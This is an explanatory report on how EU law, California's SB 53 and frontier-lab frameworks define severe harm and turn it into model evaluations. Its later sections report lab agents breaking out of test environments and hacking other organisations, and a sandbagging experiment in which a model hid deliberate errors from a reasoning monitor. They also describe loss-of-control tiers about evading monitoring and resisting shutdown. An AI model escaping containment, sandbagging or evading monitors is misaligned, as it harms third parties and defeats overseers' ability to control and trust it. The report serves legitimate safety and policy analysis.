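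The weak point is that the older model need not have gone through the full process. It can instead be any sufficiently well-understood model that was on the market before the Code came out, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A provider could therefore compare a new model with one that nobody tested to the Code's standard.

Small and medium-sized companies can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help finding outside evaluators, but they still have to assess the four named risks. Between full assessments, all signatories can run quicker, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

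### Why discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft, from November 2024, had six compulsory risks: versions of the present four, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the present four were compulsory, and discrimination was among the further risks that a provider could consider. The final version requires providers to search for further risks, but it does not return discrimination to the compulsory list.

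The final Code still lists automated AI research among the capabilities that can lead to systemic risk, and its entry on loss of control mentions models that create or improve other AI systems. A lab has to consider automated AI research as a possible cause of harm, but doesn't need separate risk tiers for it.

The argument for a short list rests on the word "specific". The experts who led the drafting call this the "core component" of the definition and asked the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A simple program can reject job applicants unfairly, so discrimination does not obviously need an advanced model. It also depends on how an employer uses the model, which the model's provider may not know. EU equality and data protection law already applies to the employer, and the AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as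 recruitment will too.

Critics saw the change as a way of rewriting the law. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained to the Commission that a voluntary code was narrowing what legislators had agreed. The Act's text supports them well, since Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. Their case is stronger now that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, because part of the law meant to address discriminatory uses is not yet in effect.

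The drafters' reading of "specific" is convincing for ordinary bias, but much less so as a reason to treat threats to rights in general as secondary. A model that could read millions of private messages and pick out a government's critics would threaten people's rights because of its advanced capabilities. The Commission also seems to consider the question open. According to Xinhua, when it announced the start of enforcement, it named four dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The Code's list has CBRN instead of fundamental rights. The Commission's list was a summary for the press and doesn't change the Code, but a provider that found no risks to rights should expect questions.

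### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The European Commission answers that the Code adds no obligations and only helps providers meet existing ones. Both have a point, since the Act requires evaluations but has no rule about random samples or 20-day searches for outside experts, and Meta can still propose other methods. However, CSET notes that the Code indicates how much depth and rigour the Commission might expect from companies that choose their own methods. A company that refuses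 to sign may therefore face a similar standard and be less certain how to meet it.

### What the Commission has enforced since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the duties. The AI Office promised not to reproach signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice.

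Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Gao 2026; Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

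The Commission has few people to use these powers. The responsible unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone, with better pay and faster hiring. They had also asked for a whistleblower channel, which the AI Office now has.

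The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

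That question had become urgent over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as the first test of the Act's enforcement, and lawyers disagree over whether its research exemption covers them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not yet announced whether either company's risk assessment met the standard of Article 55.

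### The EU and California compared

| | Systemic risk in the EU | Catastrophic risk in California |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Kinds of harm | Harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Deaths, serious injuries and property damage from three listed causes |
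| Models | Presumed above 10^25 operations; others by capability or designation | Above 10^26 operations |
| Duty to test | In the Act itself, with detailed methods in the Code | Mainly from the company's own framework |
| Unacceptable risk | Signatories may not proceed | No ban on release |

Secretly persuading millions of people not to vote would fit the EU's definition if a model did it, but not California's. The same is true of a cyberattack that human hackers directed with a model's help and that shut down a dozen hospitals, even if the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's definition is wider because it sets no numerical threshold, but this also leaves room for a provider and the Commission to disagree about whether a particular harm is significant enough to count.

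In California, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, whereas a signatory to the EU's Code can keep even a summary private if publishing it isn't necessary to manage the risk.

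## How do the labs themselves define severe harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic both set much higher thresholds for severe harm than US state law does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, those thresholds are about 40 times California's for deaths and injuries and 200 times California's for damage. OpenAI has a second framework, written with regulators in mind, that uses California's figures.

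### How OpenAI's definition changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came out in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. It defined "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition explicitly included existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. But "many" has no fixed meaning, so two employees could have disagreed about whether the definition covered a poisoning that killed 80 people.

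In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", kept the threshold for economic damage and changed "many individuals" to "thousands of people". A poisoning that killed 80 people clearly doesn't meet the new definition. The definition no longer mentions existential risk, but this makes little difference because anything that threatened humanity's survival would also kill thousands.

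To reach the $200 billion financial threshold through fraud alone, criminals using a model would have to steal about twelve times the $16.6 billion in internet crime losses that the FBI recorded for 2024.

In other ways the definition is looser than California's, which counts only property damage from a single incident and excludes falls in share prices. OpenAI refers to "economic damage" without defining it, so lost wages and lost business could count. OpenAI's definition also doesn't require the losses to come from a single incident, and it doesn't specify the period over which to add them up.

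The list of dangers changed more than the figures did. In 2023, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and "model autonomy". In 2025 it cut the list to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. The rest of the old list went to two places:

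- OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group of "Research Categories", which it studies but does not measure for every release. Two parts of the old autonomy category went there too: carrying out a long plan without human direction, and surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown.
- It took persuasion out of the framework altogether and left it to rules on how people may use its products and to investigations of misuse.

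The two lists also had different purposes. OpenAI described the 2023 list as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision, and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 list contains only dangers that meet a set of criteria, and OpenAI reviews that list periodically or when it learns something significant.

The definition also became more important to release decisions. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below in every category after the company added safeguards. Staff could apply this rule by comparing the model's abilities with a written description of each level, without estimating how many people might die. The 2025 rules drop the low and medium levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Staff therefore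 have to judge how much risk of severe harm remains, and that judgment depends on whether "severe harm" means 80 deaths or 8,000.

### The five criteria for tracking a danger

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, presents clear criteria for choosing which dangers to prioritise as one of its main improvements. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is:

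1. plausible, so that staff can identify a chain of causes leading from frontier AI to severe harm;
2. measurable, with evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm;
3. severe, with at least one plausible threat model that reaches the bar of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars;
4. net new, which means that nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI;
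5. instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm immediately or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

A danger must meet all five criteria, so it can far exceed the severity threshold and still be left off the list. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI moved them to the Research Categories because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. A nuclear explosion could kill far more than a few thousand people, but the danger seems to fail the requirement that it be measurable because of that secrecy.

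OpenAI can count a threat as "net new" because of its scale, its cost or who carries it out, as well as the type of weapon. For example, a trained chemist could have made a nerve agent in 2021, but a beginner who made the same agent cheaply with a model's help would still be a net new threat. The baseline is fixed at 2021, so OpenAI also can't dismiss a danger just because a competitor's model from last year already creates it.

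However, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The definition of severe harm stays the same.

The last criterion excludes most slow harms. Suppose a popular model's slightly wrong advice about medicines killed 5,000 people over three years. That many deaths would meet OpenAI's threshold, but they would build up gradually, and the company could correct the model once somebody noticed the pattern, so OpenAI would probably not track the danger. Prolonged AI fraud would probably fail this criterion for the same reason, even if the losses passed $200 billion.

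The criteria still leave a lot to judgement, as OpenAI's treatment of self-improvement shows. OpenAI tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, even though this doesn't directly kill anyone, because capabilities could start to grow faster than its staff can identify and control new risks, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. A model that can copy itself and resist shutdown seems at least as direct a threat, but OpenAI doesn't track that danger because it considers the threat models too immature.

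OpenAI makes these judgements internally. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI takes advice from outside experts and the US government where it considers this appropriate, but neither can add a danger to the list.

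OpenAI still commits to developing threat models and tests for the dangers in its Research Categories, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. Some of these dangers also affect how it assesses the tracked ones. For instance, if a model deliberately does badly on tests, staff must find a way around this or assume that its real abilities are at the top of the plausible range.

### Why OpenAI has a second definition

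OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May 2026. The framework uses "systemic risk" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Its definition includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

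OpenAI now uses "severe harm" in two senses. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe harm under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. Both documents contain almost the same sentence about evaluating "a risk of severe harm" through a holistic process, and only the surrounding text shows how many deaths the term requires.

OpenAI's figure also differs slightly from California's. SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, whereas OpenAI's sentence mentions only deaths. An explosion that killed 20 people and seriously injured 500 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's stated one. This difference may have no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including" and says elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

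The list of dangers combines EU and California rules. It includes the four risks from the EU's Code of Practice: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For loss of control, it starts with the Code's definition and adds California's list of crimes that a model might commit on its own. For cyber offence, it follows the EU, so it also covers attacks that humans direct.

This second list includes dangers that OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier. Nuclear and radiological weapons return as part of CBRN, along with manipulation, which takes the place of the earlier persuasion category. For both, though, the new document explains OpenAI's approach more than it assesses the danger. OpenAI repeats its reasons for concentrating on biological and chemical threats and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory".

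OpenAI says it keeps the two documents separate because it intends the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's changing practices. That framework therefore "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability, however much computing power the training took. A small model with unexpectedly strong biological skills could therefore fall under it while staying below the legal cut-offs for training compute. The framework also covers important AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer document covers internal use only in some cases. But its threshold for the amount of harm is much higher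 than the law's.

Having two documents also gives OpenAI a legal advantage, although the company doesn't mention it. California can penalise a large developer for breaking the promises in its official framework, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. If OpenAI had used a single document, the Attorney General might have been able to enforce every experimental commitment in the Preparedness Framework. The separation lets OpenAI try out stricter practices at little legal risk, but it makes some of its most demanding promises among the hardest to enforce. The Midas Project's September complaint arose from the same separation, because OpenAI had published results under the older framework after promising risk tiers in the newer one.

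The company's legal staff oversee updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, following the timetable that SB 53 sets for reviews and published changes. The Preparedness Framework has a change log but no such timetable.

Whether severe harm means 50 deaths or thousands has had little effect on what OpenAI tests for. The highest risk tiers in the new document repeat the old one's capability thresholds almost word for word. In biology, for example, both describe a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. That makes some sense, because the same weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000, depending on the weather and the size of the crowd.

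The figure could matter more when OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Small attacks are generally easier to carry out than huge ones, so safeguards might make thousands of deaths very unlikely but leave a noticeable chance of 60 deaths. A reviewer applying the Preparedness Framework could approve a model with those safeguards even though a reviewer using California's figures might not.

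### Definitions at other labs

Anthropic makes a similar division. Its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, and separate documents cover the statutory meaning. The policy's bar is higher than OpenAI's, since an attack could kill 5,000 people without threatening human existence or destabilising global systems. Anthropic's vocabulary is less confusing in one respect, because the company doesn't present its own threshold and the legal one as the same.

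Anthropic, too, shortened its list of dangers when it dropped cyberattacks from its main policy in February 2026. California's definition includes autonomous cyberattacks, so Anthropic still has to address them in its legal documents. Both companies' frameworks now omit a danger that the law requires them to address.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. It described the danger as expected harm "at severe scale". The company also expanded its treatment of misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The previous version took only an exploratory approach, relying on warning levels for when a model starts to think deceptively.

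The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and the term "net new" appears in both frameworks. OpenAI also notes that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Borrowing makes the frameworks easier to compare, but it can also spread mistakes, such as a criterion that wrongly excludes slow harms.

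| Document | Key word | Amount of harm | Link between model and harm | Dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), 2023 | Catastrophic | Severe harm to or death of "many individuals", or hundreds of billions of dollars | Could result in or lead to the harm | Cyberattacks, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 2025 | Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Plausible chain of causes and a net new outcome | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
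| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Systemic, severe | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Materially contributes | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 2026 | Catastrophic | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence | For chemical and biological weapons, significant help | Include chemical and biological weapons |
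| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, 2025 | Severe | "Severe scale" | Additional expected harm | Include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, misalignment |

Only OpenAI's rows contain figures. A company that avoids figures is freer to respond to a danger that would kill hundreds of people, but also to ignore one, and outsiders can't show that it chose wrongly.

### The case for a high bar

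OpenAI explains in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It notes that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

In OpenAI's worst biological scenario, a new pathogen could kill millions of people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills five million people has the same expected death toll as an attack that is certain to kill 500. Staff who divided their time according to how often each harm occurs would spend almost none of it on the epidemic, because it has never happened.

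The most thorough tests are also expensive. OpenAI's deeper investigations can include laboratory studies and trials by outside experts. The company now releases models so often that it relies on automated tests for routine checks. If it tracked 30 dangers, it would probably test each one only superficially.

A high bar may also make drastic promises easier to keep. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level before the company has specified adequate safeguards. A company might stop work on a valuable product to prevent a pandemic, but it is much less likely to do so for every risk that could injure a few dozen people.

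### The case against it

A lab may neglect harms that fall between the legal threshold and its own, though for weapons this is less of a problem than it appears. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a known chemical weapon is useful whether the weapon would kill 60 people or 6,000, so OpenAI's tests already cover many smaller attacks.

The high bar has a greater effect on which kinds of harm a company tracks. Persuasion is the best-known example. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks did not fit the definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. In the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and quoted the 2023 description of the highest level of danger, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. While accepting that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion,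 thezvi denied that this excuses OpenAI from working on them.

The criticism is strong because OpenAI's own 2023 text described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and a danger of that size can hardly be too small for the framework. Persuasion may not easily meet the other criteria, since it is hard to measure and its effects may appear gradually. If so, severity is a poor explanation for the decision.

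OpenAI's assurance about smaller harms is also hard to check. The framework ties each tracked danger to a published threshold and to safeguards that must be in place before release. For persuasion, OpenAI listed mainly rules for users and investigations of misuse. Investigations may catch a propaganda campaign after it has started, but they do not commit the company to holding back a model that is too good at propaganda.

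Another problem is that nobody knows in advance how many people an attack would kill. The toll of a cyberattack on a hospital network depends on how long the systems stay down and whether nearby hospitals have room, so one honest analyst could estimate 40 deaths and another 4,000. If a definition depends on such an estimate, a company close to a release date has a reason to prefer the lower one. OpenAI's five criteria partly avoid this problem because they require only one plausible scenario that reaches the threshold.

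### What OpenAI changed after the 2026 breakouts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach killed nobody and caused far less than $200 billion in damage, so it was nowhere near severe harm, but it showed that the framework needed work. On 7 August, OpenAI also determined that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

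OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) concluded that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) used the stronger word "rewriting".

The planned changes concern when and how OpenAI protects against a dangerous model, and none of them alters how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training as well as release. It had already paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also began to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools during that kind of training or in evaluations.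 OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

The breach exposed a weakness in how the 2025 framework decides which models to examine during development. OpenAI applies the framework to an unfinished model if the company's own forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, a dangerous model can go unexamined. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. A lower harm threshold would not have corrected that underestimate.

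OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal requires no deaths or minimum loss, so OpenAI chose a far lower threshold for this purpose than those in its own frameworks.

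On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each stage. Astra was the first model to receive this rating, which OpenAI gave under its April 2025 framework. The company had written in that framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical.

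OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026, but it has described its new safeguards in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that engineers prepare in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to "codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

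Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, most safeguards begin when tests suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold. With a safety case, the company would have to argue before each training run that the risk was acceptable, even if no test had indicated a problem. The company would still need to decide which harm to rule out. A safety case that covered only harms that kill thousands of people could leave out another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

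## How does a number of deaths become a test?

Laws and company frameworks set harm thresholds in deaths and dollars of damage, but labs score models on correct answers, working exploits and finished tasks. The number of deaths influences which attacks a lab considers, but no formula connects it to the score a model has to reach.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 200 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.01 × 200 = 20 deaths a year. A new model then raises the chance of success to 3%, so the extra expected deaths are:

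10 × (0.03 − 0.01) × 200 = 40 a year

The chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 10% to about 26%. A lab could turn this danger into a test as follows:

1. It compares the attack with a harm threshold. An attack that kills 200 people exceeds California's threshold of 50 deaths, but not OpenAI's own threshold of thousands. The expected 40 deaths a year make no difference to California's threshold, which applies to the toll of one incident.
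2. It writes a threat model that breaks the attack into steps. Suppose there are three, and a group has a 50% chance of managing the first, 20% the second and 10% the third. Multiplying these gives the original 1%.
3. It looks for the step that a model could make easier. If the model raises the chance of managing the third step from 10% to 30%, the overall chance becomes 3%. Making the first step certain would only bring it to 2%.
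4. It describes the worrying level of help in words, such as "can guide a beginner through the third step". This is the capability threshold.
5. It writes a proxy evaluation, a harmless set of tasks that need the same skill, and chooses a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold.
6. Senior staff weigh the score with other evidence and decide whether to treat the model as past the threshold.

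Testing one difficult step is much more practical than testing the whole attack. A realistic trial of the whole attack would be dangerous, and it would need more participants because fewer people would succeed. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% takes more than 700 people in each of two groups, one with the model and one without. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% takes only about 60 in each.

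But such a test can't measure how many groups will try the attack or how many people a successful attack will kill. The extra expected deaths fall from 40 to 8 if there are two attempts a year instead of ten, and rise to 400 if there are 100, even though the model and its test scores stay the same.

### When small attacks add up

Suppose criminals use a model to carry out 1,000 attacks in a year, each costing its victim $2 million. The losses total $2 billion, but California's threshold is $1 billion for a single incident, and each attack causes only 1/500 of that amount. Unless a court treated all the attacks as one incident, none would legally count as catastrophic. A lab that based its threat models only on the legal threshold would have no reason to test for such attacks.

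Labs may test for this anyway, because their capability thresholds describe abilities rather than totals. OpenAI's examples for its middle tier of cyber risk include a model that can "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks". That describes the 1,000 attacks well, even though OpenAI's framework uses California's single-incident figure.

### The tiers that OpenAI uses

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for each of these dangers:

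| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods | Removes obstacles for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
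| CBRN | Little more help than a search engine, or minor help for experts | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to | Works at roughly expert level and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

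None of the tiers contains a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for these three dangers, but the framework gives no estimates.

The CBRN tiers still correspond to different harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the matching levels "High" and "Critical". It links High to more frequent attacks with known weapons and Critical to new weapons that could kill millions. In the worked example's terms, a Tier 2 model mainly raises the number of successful attacks, while a Tier 3 model raises the number of people each attack could kill.

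OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic cyberattack scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Losses of $5 billion would fit the last description and exceed California's threshold, but fall far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

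The tiers for loss of control are the hardest to connect to a harm. They describe how skilled and stealthy a model is, but not how its escape would lead to deaths or damage. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

### A comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons specifies the harm more fully than OpenAI's Tier 3 does. It applies to a model that can replace scarce experts, allowing a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates to do work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also have the potential to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Tier 3 requires only that the model can "enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the biological work itself.

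The verb in a threshold can decide a borderline case. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the threshold, because the company distinguishes greatly helping a team from replacing a specialist the team lacks. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and reached the same conclusion about the later Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". Under OpenAI's wording, staff would have had to decide whether the help was enough to "enable" an expert.

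### The scores behind a precautionary decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons, the level that corresponds to Tier 2. According to the system card, OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that people pick up by doing experiments and the ability to work out why one has failed. Its staff used four sets of questions to test this:

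| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments (322 questions) | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Finding errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
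| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers. This changed the result of one test, on hands-on knowledge, where it raised Astra's score from the equivalent of 38 correct answers out of 60 to 54, above the 48 it needed.

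With the adjustment, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds. But OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests, on hands-on knowledge and unpublished procedures, have become saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between strong models. Of the other two tests, Astra clearly passed the one on virology and failed the one on published procedures. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, which requires safeguards against misuse before release. It added that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change this conclusion.

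These mixed results made the cautious reading reasonable, but no calculation connects a score of 31% in virology to thousands of deaths. OpenAI uses expert performance as a convention, presumably because a model that outscores four experts in five could teach a novice something useful. The comparison groups are also small. With only 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on two or three people's scores.

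OpenAI also ran four tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra missed the threshold on all of them. In these tests, a model has to predict the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. On one, the threshold was 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the thresholds for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

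Anthropic made a similar precautionary decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It turned on stronger protections because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

### Why tests rule out more easily than they confirm

An attack succeeds only if every step does. If a model can't help with an essential step that an attacker can't manage alone, the attacker still can't carry out the attack, however much the model helps with the rest. But even if a model is excellent at explaining why an experiment failed, the person using it could still lack the materials, equipment or manual skill. OpenAI therefore says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

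A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried thoroughly to draw out the model's abilities, and users may later find better prompts or tools than the testers had. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It tries to test with the strongest available settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

These two principles are in tension. A model's failure on a test can rule out a capability, but if every score is a lower bound, the same model might pass next month with better tools. Labs deal with this by leaving a safety margin and by erring on the side of caution when results are unclear.

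A model could also sandbag, which means failing a test on purpose. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sandbagged only because the testers told it to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

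The result matters for every danger on OpenAI's list, because a model that can evade monitoring of its reasoning could make its biology and cyber scores look harmless too. The Tier 2 description of loss of control includes this ability. Astra doesn't clearly fit the description, since a monitor that could also see its actions caught nearly all its attempts in a separate sabotage test.

Tests can also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. By August the problem had grown.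 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### Confirming a threshold for cyberattacks

Testers can confirm a dangerous capability more easily in cybersecurity than in biology, because they can let a model attack real software in a closed environment. Astra's cyberattack rating, like its biology rating, was at first based on a failure to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 7 August, also reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and had added monitoring of all uses of the model as an agent.

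Over the next few weeks, OpenAI looked for direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but the result wasn't conclusive because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

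Finally, OpenAI's experts gave Astra two well-defended targets, a web browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

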